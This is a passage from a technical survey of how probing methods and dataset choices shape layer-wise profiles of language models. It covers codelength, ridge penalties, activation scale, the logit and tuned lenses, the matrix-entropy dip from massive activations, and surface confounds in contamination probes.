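Codelength also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy does. Their accuracies on real tags were so close that the order depended on the random seed. Layer 1 was ahead by 0.17 points with one seed and behind by 0.10 with another. The codelengths differed by about 20%, and layer 1 had the shorter one with all five seeds. Codelength and selectivity are both meant to correct for what the probe can learn by itself, but ELMo's profile peaks at layer 1 by codelength and at layer 2 by selectivity.

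Compression also has a natural baseline of 1, the score when using the probe takes as many bits as sending the labels without it. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained small Transformers to inflect words written as speech sounds, then probed them for features such as whether a sound is voiced. When they shuffled the labels, every compression score fell below 1, so using the probe took more bits.

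### Codelength profiles of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) used compression to compare 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on five of the tasks that Tenney and colleagues had used for BERT. In all three models, compression started low, peaked somewhere in the middle and fell towards the last layer. Compared with BERT, the peaks came earlier in XLNet and later in ELECTRA.

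They chose compression because mixing weights can mislead when some layers have longer vectors than others. XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its later layers, so a probe that combines all the layers has to give the embeddings a large weight for them to have any effect, however little they contribute. An earlier study found such a weight and concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer to work out which words refer to the same thing. Measuring codelength avoids this problem because each layer gets its own probe, so a layer's score doesn't depend on how long its vectors are compared with those of other layers.

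Fayyaz and colleagues summarised each curve by its centre of gravity, weighting each layer by its compression. This has the same weakness as weighting by raw accuracy, because a layer with no information still has a compression of about 1 and so still gets weight. That would tend to hide differences between models, so the reported differences are probably real.

They suggest that the training objectives explain the order. BERT and XLNet have to reproduce words in their final layers, which may require discarding some of the context, while ELECTRA has to detect words that another model has replaced, which requires context through the final layer. This explanation agrees with what Voita and colleagues found when they varied only the objective. The comparison between these models is weaker evidence than theirs, because XLNet also differs from BERT in architecture.

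The ranking of the models also changed with the score. XLNet had a higher F1 than BERT on coreference (91.3 against 91.2) but lower compression (3.97 against 4.58). The ranking also reversed for relation classification. The F1 scores came from probes that combined all the layers and the compression figures from each model's best single layer, so the choice of score may not be the only cause of these reversals.

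### How many examples the probe gets

The layer with the highest probe accuracy on a few hundred training examples may not have the highest on a few hundred thousand. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with a label that depends on whether a fixed subset of d input bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose one representation contains the label with 10% of its values flipped, and another contains the raw bits. A probe on the noisy label reaches 90% accuracy after very few examples and never improves. A probe on the raw bits that can solve equations to find the subset does badly until it has seen about d examples, and then gets every label right.

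They found a similar crossover in ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss, 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Loss, 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The embedding layer (layer 0) has the best codelength of any layer with 461 examples, but the worst by a large margin with the full dataset. A probe on this layer probably learns common words quickly, because a word like "the" always has the same vector, but it can never learn to use context. In later layers, a word's vector varies from sentence to sentence, which slows learning at first but lets the probe do better with more data. For the same model and task, the profile therefore worsens with depth at 461 examples and improves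 after layer 0 with the full dataset.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss and counting how many examples the probe needs to reach it. With a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed the whole dataset, and layer 0 never reached the target. With only 461 examples, no layer reached it, so this method gives no ranking, whereas codelength would have given a misleading one. But the researcher must choose the target, and when two layers' learning curves cross, the layer that needs fewer examples to reach an easy target can need more to reach a strict one.

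The right sample size depends on the purpose. An engineer who will only ever have 500 labelled examples of deception should pick the layer that does best with 500, and Whitney and colleagues accept ordinary validation scores as reasonable in such cases. A claim about how the model is organised should hold across a wide range of sample sizes.

### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

Once every layer scores close to 100%, accuracy can't show whether one layer separates the classes more clearly than another. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes a second score for this situation. It uses linear probes trained on OLMo-2 1B to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and barely changed over the next 32,000.

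To measure fragility, the paper adds random noise to the test activations and increases it until the probe's accuracy drops below 60%. The noise level at which this happens is the critical noise, and a low value means the layer is fragile.

For a linear probe, critical noise depends mainly on how far the examples are from the boundary between the classes. An example with score s is at distance d = |s| / ‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. Noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate moves the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount that also has standard deviation σ. If the probe classifies every example correctly and all are at distance d, its accuracy under noise is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 60% when σ is about 4d, so two layers with perfect accuracy and distances of 1 and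 3 would have critical noise of about 4 and 12.

The same calculation shows a problem with comparing critical noise across layers. Multiplying every activation by 8 makes all the distances, and therefore the critical noise, 8 times as large without changing the information in the layer. In OLMo-2 1B, typical activations were about 8 times as large in late layers as in early ones. At the end of the 36,000 steps, the critical noise was 7 times as large in late layers as in early ones, but only about twice as large after the paper rescaled the activations in every layer to the same size. The paper recommends the rescaled version for comparing layers, but does not claim that the remaining difference reflects robustness.

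Fragility may be more useful for comparing models at the same layer. The paper compared copies of OLMo-2 1B fine-tuned on moral stories, on blunt moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral text. The probes' peak accuracy was 74–75% for all three, but average critical noise was 5.6 for the statements, 7.4 for the stories and 6.9 for the non-moral text. Most of the gap between statements and stories disappeared after rescaling, and the 95% confidence interval for what remained (0.01 to 0.91) only just excluded zero. Fragility was designed for probes with accuracy near the ceiling, and these were well below it, so the comparison does not test that use.

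### Whether a probe should be as strong as possible

Selectivity and codelength both penalise probes for learning too much of the task themselves. Pimentel and colleagues, who aim to estimate mutual information, reject the idea behind such penalties because they see no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the activations.

Their argument is sound for mutual information, but it would make most profiles pointless, since a perfect probe's curve would be flat whatever the model does. For example, a second language model used as the probe could get excellent scores from the layer-0 vectors of every token, but those scores would mostly describe the second model. A profile is informative because its probes can't do all the computation that the model's later layers do, so it makes more sense to measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

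The two sides disagree less in practice than in their arguments. Pimentel and colleagues judge a probe by how much it gains over a version of the input without context, while Hewitt and Liang use control tasks. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* shows that the two methods have the same error, apart from terms that don't affect the choice of probe, and that they led to very similar choices in experiments.

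Usable information, selectivity and codelength each define ease of extraction differently. *Pareto Probing* (2020) trains probes of many sizes and keeps those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, which avoids choosing a single trade-off between the two. Plotting the accuracy of these probes against their complexity gives a frontier for each representation.

Applying this to a profile would give one frontier per layer. If layer 8 has a higher frontier than layer 2 at every level of complexity, their ranking doesn't depend on probe size. If the frontiers cross, one layer will rank higher with a small probe and the other with a large probe, and neither ranking is more correct. The paper also proposes reducing each frontier to a single number, the area under it, but this requires an upper limit on complexity. When frontiers cross, the choice of limit can determine which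 layer scores higher.

Strong probes are still the right choice for showing that information is absent. For example, a test of whether a layer's activations reveal a user's identity should use the most powerful probe available, because an attacker could do the same.

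## How activation scale, coordinates and the extraction point change the curve

Two layers can represent a property equally well and still get different scores because the vectors at one layer are longer than at the other. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, for example, had to correct for an eightfold growth in vector length in OLMo-2 1B. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers as common in Transformers.

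*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason why the residual stream grows. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The squared lengths add up on average, so the stream has a length of about √L after L blocks. Later blocks have to add longer vectors to have the same influence, which makes the stream grow even faster.

Some models depart from this pattern. In Gemma 7B, most tokens' vectors start out very long, shrink, and grow again in the late layers, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*.

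Each block rescales the activation vector before using it, so the block's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. Many probes, however, are sensitive to scale.

### What a fixed penalty does

Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to stop a probe from fitting noise. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

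Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i, xᵢ is its activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is the same at every layer, it restricts the probe more where the activations are small.

Suppose there are 100 examples, half labelled +1 and half −1. The activation has one coordinate, equal to s times the label, and the ridge penalty λ is 100. The best weight is s / (s² + 1), which gives R² = 1 − 1 / (1 + s²)².

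| Scale s | Weight needed for a perfect fit | Penalty on that weight | Weight the probe learns | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9999 | 100% |

The activation determines the label perfectly in every row. But at the smallest scale, a perfect fit would have a penalty of 10,000, while predicting zero for every example gives a squared error of only 100, so the probe predicts values close to zero. If the three rows were successive layers, the R² profile would rise steeply even though the layers hold identical information.

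Accuracy does not change here because the predictions always have the right sign. R² and log loss are more likely to change because they depend on the size of the predictions. With many noisy coordinates, accuracy can change too, because the penalty affects which coordinates the probe relies on.

For any linear probe with this kind of penalty, multiplying all the activations by s has the same effect as dividing λ by s². If activations grow eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, as in OLMo-2 1B, a fixed penalty would be about 60 times weaker in the late layers. A penalty that is too strong for the early layers can produce a false rise in the profile, and one that is too weak for the late layers can produce a false decline by letting the probe overfit there. More data reduces the first problem. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, R² at the smallest scale is 0.75.

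Refitting the probes with several penalties is an easy way to check whether a change in accuracy between layers comes from activation scale. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) did this for TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Linear probe accuracy jumped between layers 8 and 9, and the jump stayed between 29 and 32 percentage points as the penalty varied by a factor of 10,000. Since that is equivalent to varying the activations' scale by a factor of 100, ordinary growth in scale between two layers can't explain the jump.

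### What standardising fixes and what it distorts

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate varies by the same amount at every layer. In the ridge example, it sets all three scales to 1, and R² is 0.75 at every layer.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) standardised activations because the variances of individual coordinates differed substantially between layers. It notes that most earlier studies trained linear probes on raw activations. Coordinates also vary by different amounts within a layer, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a uniform penalty then favours the high-variance ones. That study standardises both training and test examples using means and standard deviations calculated from the training examples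 alone.

The penalty strength, λ, still has to be chosen after standardising. *RAPTOR* (2026) standardises each layer and chooses λ on validation data, separately for every model, layer and concept. If the range of candidate values is wide enough, choosing λ this way removes the effect of overall scale even without standardising, because longer vectors lead to a larger λ.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies coordinates that barely vary. If those coordinates contain mostly noise, the probe has more noise to overfit. Converting a standardised probe back to a direction in the original activations means dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which gives the nearly constant coordinates the largest boost. In *Refit the Probe*, most probe directions captured tens of times as much of the activations' variation as a random direction did, but for a pre-trained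 Mamba model on a parity task, the probe direction captured no more than a random one. Capturing so little variation hardly affects a profile, but it matters if a researcher later wants to remove the direction from the model.

Outliers cause the opposite problem. Suppose a coordinate varies by about ±1 on most tokens but equals 1,000 on one token in every hundred. Its standard deviation is about 100, so standardising shrinks the ordinary variation to about ±0.01. A penalised probe would make little use of that coordinate, even if its ordinary variation matched the label perfectly. Real models have outliers of this size, mostly on the first token, so it is safer to leave that token out when training a probe on individual tokens.

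The model rescales each vector by dividing it by a measure of that vector's size, whereas standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across examples. A standardised probe can therefore do well by using a coordinate that has very little effect on the next block.

### Reading every layer with the last layer's weights

The logit lens reads every layer with the model's own output weights instead of fitting a new probe to each. For the vector xₖ at layer k, it calculates

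scores = U · N(xₖ)

Here N is the model's final normalisation and U contains the output weights, so the result is one score for each token in the vocabulary. The method works only if layer k represents the next-token prediction along the same directions as the last layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a mismatch between these directions "representational drift".

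The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

scores = U · N((I + Aₖ)xₖ + bₖ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. If Aₖ and bₖ are both zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

The logit lens and the tuned lens can give very different curves. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the score for geography questions at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.26 with the logit lens and 0.70 with the tuned lens. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens's top predictions in early layers are mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most common, probably because the lens can't decode those layers and most of the vocabulary is outside the top 1,000. The tuned lens's top predictions in those layers are often common tokens.

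A lens that had learned nothing from the activations would also predict common tokens, because it could do no better than guess by frequency. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether a bias from training the lens explained its early predictions. Its results held, and it concluded that the tuned lens reflects information in the early layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens and linear probes on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. The linear probes did best at 25–75% of depth and then declined. They attribute the difference to the task, arguing that producing an answer requires the late layers while classification benefits from the middle ones. The readout probably contributes too, because the logit lens uses the model's output weights,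 which are designed to match the last layer, whereas a new probe can adapt to each layer.

The tuned lens isn't always the better choice. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it shows how early that output can be guessed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes this from what the model is computing at that layer, and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. If a model works out a country before naming its capital, the tuned lens may show the capital at a layer where the model is still working out the country.

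The tuned lens's correction can also make readings worse. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the image tokens of four vision-language models and counted how many tokens gave interpretable words. The tuned lens did worse in three of the models. In a model built on OLMo, it helped in early layers but lowered the share of interpretable tokens by 31–44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31.

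*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a restricted tuned lens that could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them. This lens made the expected outputs slightly less readable in four of six models. It can't rotate the vectors, so it can fail just because the information lies along different directions. Its failure therefore seems to be weaker evidence that the information is not decodable than a more flexible lens's failure would be, though the paper treats it as stronger evidence.

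The logit lens reads only the directions that the output weights read, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* looked for the best layer at which to push Gemma-2-2B towards an answer by adding a vector to its activations. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so for only one. The choice of lens has made little difference in other studies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other in an exploratory check and found no sign that this affected its results.

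### Which probes are unaffected by a change of coordinates

Suppose the vectors at one layer are an invertible affine transformation of those at another:

x′ = Mx + c

The matrix M can rotate, stretch or shear the vectors, and c shifts them. Any linear score on x has an exact counterpart on x′, so the best linear probe does equally well on both. A logit lens would usually do worse on at least one.

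Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which families of probes have this stability. They prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under mild conditions their final-layer vectors are related by an affine transformation. A probe family whose success depended on which model's coordinates it used would be measuring something arbitrary.

Some families of probes form a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that adding two probes or multiplying one by a number gives another probe in the family. If such a family is stable under every invertible affine transformation, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which is enough to read the product of two signs in the earlier example of "good" and "not bad". In Pythia models, probes that included a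 product of two linear scores beat linear probes by 17 to 20 AUROC points on a task about agreement between tokens.

A family that allows only a few chosen products of coordinates isn't stable, because rotating the vectors turns one product into a mixture of many. The random forests that did badly in Li and Subramani's tests have a similar weakness. Small neural networks fall outside the theorem because the sum of two 64-unit networks may need 128 units, but their first layer of weights can still absorb an affine transformation.

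Lee and Kondor's theorem covers which probes are available, but a penalty affects which of them is fitted. A probe's equivalent in the new coordinates may need larger weights, in which case ridge regression penalises it more. In the ridge example, changing s, which is an affine transformation, moved R² from 0.02 to nearly 1.

Stretching the activations affects ridge regression, but rotating them doesn't, because rotation leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged. Standardising first removes the effect of stretching individual coordinates but makes the result depend on rotation, because the standard deviations depend on the axes. Whitening avoids both problems by standardising along the activations' principal directions of variation. However, it magnifies the directions with the least variation, where noise is most likely to dominate.

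### Matrix entropy and the mid-depth dip

Some layer-wise curves need neither labels nor probes. Matrix entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. To compute it for one prompt, stack the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The square of each singular value is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one principal direction. Then

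pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

If the squared length is spread evenly over eight directions, H is 3 bits. If it all lies along one direction, H is 0.

Skean and colleagues found that the entropy of Pythia-410M's vectors drops markedly in the middle layers and then recovers, with a more pronounced dip in larger Pythia models. They link the dip to the mid-depth hump in text-embedding scores and interpret it as the model compressing its input. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

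Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip to the first token. In most of the six models they plotted, its vector suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, usually within the first few layers. The entropy drops at the same layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that these "massive activations" emerge in a single layer. Gemma 7B is an exception, because its first token's vector is large from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink instead.

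Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector is enough to cause the drop. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Then

p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

(Their full bound is slightly tighter because it also includes the other vectors' alignment with the first.) When M is much larger than R, p₁ is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0.

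Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer, M is a million and R is 99, so p₁ is 0.9999. The entropy falls to about 0.002 bits, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed.

To test the explanation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first block's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several steps, and the entropy dip disappeared only when the researchers blocked every step. The entropy recovers in late layers because the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's is less than ten times as long.

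### Whether the dip is an artefact

The dip reflects a real event in the model, because in the experiment on Llama 3 8B it disappeared when the model's computation changed and the measurement stayed the same. The long vector also has a function. In the unmodified model, most attention heads in the middle layers attend heavily to the first token, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret as a way for the heads to do nothing. In Llama 3 8B, this behaviour disappeared along with the long vector.

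"Compression" is a poor description of that event, though. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that the middle layers keep high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundant detail. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it concerns the length of one vector, not the contents of the other tokens' vectors.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled activations from many texts at the middle block and measured how much of the variance lay along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97% with the first position included and 3% without it, so the other tokens were not confined to one direction. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was 99.7% even without the first position. Dropping the first token is therefore not always enough to correct the measure.

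A better correction may be to scale every vector to the same length before calculating the entropy, which is close to what the next block does. In the 100-token example, this restores the entropy to 6.6 bits. A dip that remained in a real model after this correction would be much better evidence that the tokens' vectors had become more alike.

Without such a correction, several interpretations of entropy are doubtful. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports near-zero entropy in the middle layers of an ordinary Transformer and concludes that the token vectors have collapsed into a few directions, but one very long vector would also produce near-zero entropy. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) selects high-entropy layers from the second half of the model, treating high entropy as a sign of informativeness. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy peaks around layer 27, but this may mostly reflect the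 other token vectors growing closer in length to the longest one.

Entropy also doesn't reliably predict how useful a layer is. Rizwan and colleagues found the valley in their text-embedding scores at the low-entropy layers and the start of the recovery, where Skean and colleagues' account would put the best layers. A similar valley appeared in a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, so low entropy can't fully explain the valley either.

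Long vectors distort other label-free scores in the same way. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Variance explained can therefore look excellent at the layers with the longest vectors even when the reconstruction of the other directions is mediocre.

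### Last token or average

If a probe uses the average over tokens, a first-token vector with a very large norm can also affect a labelled profile. Suppose this vector has norm 1,000 and is nearly the same for every prompt. It contributes a vector of norm 100 to the average for a 10-token prompt, but only 50 for a 20-token prompt. The two averages then differ mainly because of prompt length, which a probe can exploit if one class tends to have longer prompts. Probing the last token instead avoids this problem.

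Rizwan and colleagues compared averaging the token vectors with using only the last token's vector. They tested both on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but differs in meaning. A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Averaging generally did better, but its curves often dipped in the middle layers, where the last-token curves stalled or rose slowly. The dip therefore depends at least partly on averaging. A long first-token vector could contribute if the averages include it, but such vectors usually appear well before the middle of the network, so they probably don't explain where the dip falls.

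### Residual stream or block output

Most profiles use the residual stream, but one can also probe what a single block adds to it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B these additions become much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. A plateau in the second half of a residual-stream profile is therefore unsurprising, but a profile of the additions may not have one.

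The entropy dip also depends on the extraction point. Skean and colleagues found a marked dip in the stream but only a mild one in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs before the model adds them to the stream. They conclude that the addition filters information. A simpler explanation is that one early block writes the long vector, which then stays in the stream but isn't in the outputs of later blocks.

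Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, found a large difference between probing the residual stream and probing the running total of MLP outputs in Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model. Their probes estimated how far each part of an image was from the camera and were scored by the share of pixels for which the estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of a reference value. On the residual stream, the score fell from 0.71 at the first layer to 0.66 near layer 8, then rose to 0.76 in the final blocks. On the running total, it was 0.80–0.84, and the two curves met only in the final blocks.

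Through the first two-thirds of the network, the stream was 100 to 1,000 times as large as any single MLP's output. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the long embedding vectors obscure the distance information early on. If so, the early dip reflects the amount of unrelated material in the stream, and the MLPs may not have lost any information about distance. Still, the next block can read only the whole stream, not the MLP total separately, so the residual-stream profile is the better guide to what later blocks can easily use.

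### Before or after the final normalisation

The last point on a profile may not measure the same thing as the others. *Refit the Probe* points out that, for models with the GPT-NeoX architecture, such as Pythia, a standard software option returns the residual stream before each block and then once more after the final normalisation. The last entry is therefore normalised, and the unnormalised output of the last block is missing. Normalisation changes the scale of the vectors, and because it divides each one by a different number, it can also change what a linear probe can read. This alone could cause a sudden rise or fall at the last layer.

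Applying a logit lens to that last entry would normalise it twice. This might explain some odd results at final layers, where the logit lens should closely match the model's own output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a logit lens score of 0.002 for geography questions at the final layer of a Qwen model, compared with 0.576 for the tuned lens. Double normalisation is only one possible cause, but it is easy to rule out by comparing the logit lens's scores with the model's output.

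A different mistake is easy to make with Mamba models. Each block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream it returns doesn't yet include that output. Saving only the stream therefore gives a profile that is one block behind. *Refit the Probe* found that the saved vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. Neither mistake produces an error message. The paper avoids both by capturing the stream directly after each block, before any final normalisation, in every model it compares.

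## How the probing examples change the curve

Probing can locate the same task at a higher layer of BERT when the dataset has long sentences than when it has short ones, even if the labels are correct and the probe is the same. The examples determine how hard each prediction is and which cues, besides the property being probed, the probe can use to tell the classes apart.

### Context length

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether context length could explain the pipeline order that Tenney and colleagues reported. They used BERT-base and seven of the eight original tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging, which labels one word at a time.

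Context length is the distance between the first and last tokens that the probe has to label. In "The keys in the drawer rattled", the subject "keys" is four tokens from its verb, so labelling that dependency has a context length of four. Labelling "Maria" as a person has a context length of zero.

For each task, the probes were trained once, on examples of every length. The test examples were then sorted by length into ranges (0–2, 3–5 and so on), and the expected layer was calculated for each range. Including longer examples raised the expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification. Attention can reach any position in one step, so distance alone does not force BERT to use more layers. Longer links may need more layers because more of the sentence's structure lies between the two ends.

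Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3–5, the dependencies had the higher expected layer. The order of semantic roles and constituents also reversed. Semantic roles had a higher expected layer than constituents in every length range, but a lower one when short semantic role examples were compared with long constituent examples.

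The invented numbers below show how a task can be lower at every length and still be higher overall.

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Named entities | 3 | 6 | 20% | 3.6 |

Dependencies are one layer lower at both lengths. Their overall value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4, while the value for entities is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6, so the order reverses. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. (These averages assume that the total gain from adding layers is the same for short and long examples. Otherwise, the length with the larger gain would count for more.)

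A fairer comparison gives both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with a quantity from causal analysis, the natural direct effect:

natural direct effect = Σ [E(c, task 2) − E(c, task 1)] · P(c | task 1)

The sum runs over the length ranges c. E(c, task) is the task's expected layer in that range, and P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples that fall in it. In the invented example, with dependencies as task 1, the effect is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, so entities are one layer above dependencies, although the uncorrected comparison puts them 0.8 layers below.

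They calculated this for every pair of tasks, using each task's own mix of lengths in turn. In one case, the difference between two tasks changed by 1.24 layers and became more than 50 times as large, a ratio that is so high because the original difference was less than 0.03 layers. In another, the difference shrank by 86%, from about 0.85 layers to 0.12. Some pairs changed order. This result is more convincing than the constructed reversals because these mixes of lengths come from real datasets.

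Slobodkin and colleagues also found that 196 rankings would be possible if each task could have any mix of context lengths. In one of them, named entities come after relation classification, and proto-roles come last. The count of 196 is a worst case, because some rankings require one task to have only its lowest-layer examples and another only its highest. Even so, it is only about 4% of the 5,040 ways to order seven tasks. The order of semantic roles and coreference, for example, never reverses, though the gap between them can become very small.

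These results give good reason to doubt that the type of task alone explains the pipeline order. They don't show that the order is an artefact of the probe, since BERT may need more layers for longer links. However, Niu and colleagues pointed out that a high expected layer can also mean that gains are spread out across layers, and this applies to long examples as much as to semantic tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each length range, which avoids having to choose a mix of lengths.

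### Surface differences between the classes

A probe will use anything that separates the two classes in its training data. If a researcher takes deceptive examples from novels and honest ones from an encyclopedia, the profile will partly reflect how well the probe can tell the two genres apart at each layer.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how large this effect can be while studying benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. One proposed detection method is to train probes to distinguish texts the model may have seen from reference texts it has not. These probes might detect traces of memorisation, but they might also detect differences in topic or style.

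Braun checked for surface differences by training a separate classifier on features such as token embeddings, character sequences and text length, plus likelihood scores from an independent model. The classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, which divides Wikipedia texts by date, but close to chance at separating training texts from held-out texts in the Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models.

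Braun then split the reference texts into two groups with about as much surface difference as the original sets, and trained probes at every layer to tell them apart. The model had seen neither group in training, so the curve cannot reflect memorisation. The last column gives the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

| Texts | Model | Accuracy of surface classifier | Span of baseline curve |
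|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, split by date | Pythia-160M | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| WikiMIA, split by date | Pythia-410M | 85.5% | 12.6 points |
| Pile, GitHub | Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 3.9 points |
| Pile, GitHub | Pythia-410M | 49.4% | 3.1 points |
| Pile, Wikipedia | Pythia-160M | 51.7% | 2.9 points |
| Pile, Wikipedia | Pythia-410M | 52.1% | 2.7 points |

The WikiMIA curves rose steeply to a peak in the middle of the network and then fell. Without the baseline, a researcher could easily have taken a 29-point hump like this for the profile of memorisation.

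Across the six audits, the span had a correlation of 0.87 with the surface classifier's accuracy. The audits form two clusters, and the correlation mostly reflects the gap between them, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Within the four Pile audits the correlation is negative, although the differences are tiny. The two WikiMIA audits used the same texts but had very different spans, so surface difference isn't the only influence. Differences between the models or the random division of the reference texts may also have affected the span.

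The hump suggests that linear probes detect differences in topic or style most easily in the middle layers of these models. It is not a measurement error, but attributing it to the property named in the labels would be a mistake.

### Why the matched baseline did not settle the question

If the baseline shows what surface differences alone would produce, subtracting it should leave the part of the curve that comes from memorisation. Braun's test statistic is

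T = Σ wₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ)

where Aₖ is the accuracy of the original probe at layer k and Bₖ is the accuracy of the baseline probe. The weights wₖ add up to zero, so moving a whole curve up or down has no effect and only its shape counts.

To build the baseline, Braun ranks the reference texts by a surface feature and compares texts from the two ends of the ranking. Braun then searches for the division that brings the probe's accuracy at layer 0 closest to its accuracy in the original comparison. Matching at layer 0 makes sense because an average of token embeddings contains only surface information. The reference set must be twice as large as the suspect set so that the baseline probes have as many examples as the original ones.

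In simulations where surface differences became 50% easier to decode with depth, testing for contamination against a flat baseline gave false positives in 72% of clean cases. Using the matched baseline reduced this to the intended 5%.

Braun then tried the method on 1.4-billion-parameter models from an earlier study, whose training data included a random subset of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning. The remaining questions could serve as the reference set, and the surface classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. One of four tests appeared to detect contamination (p = 0.0075). That result came from a model trained on each question 7 times, but the tests on a model trained on them 50 times found nothing significant. The statistic for the 7-repetition model also changed sign when the probe read only the start of each item.

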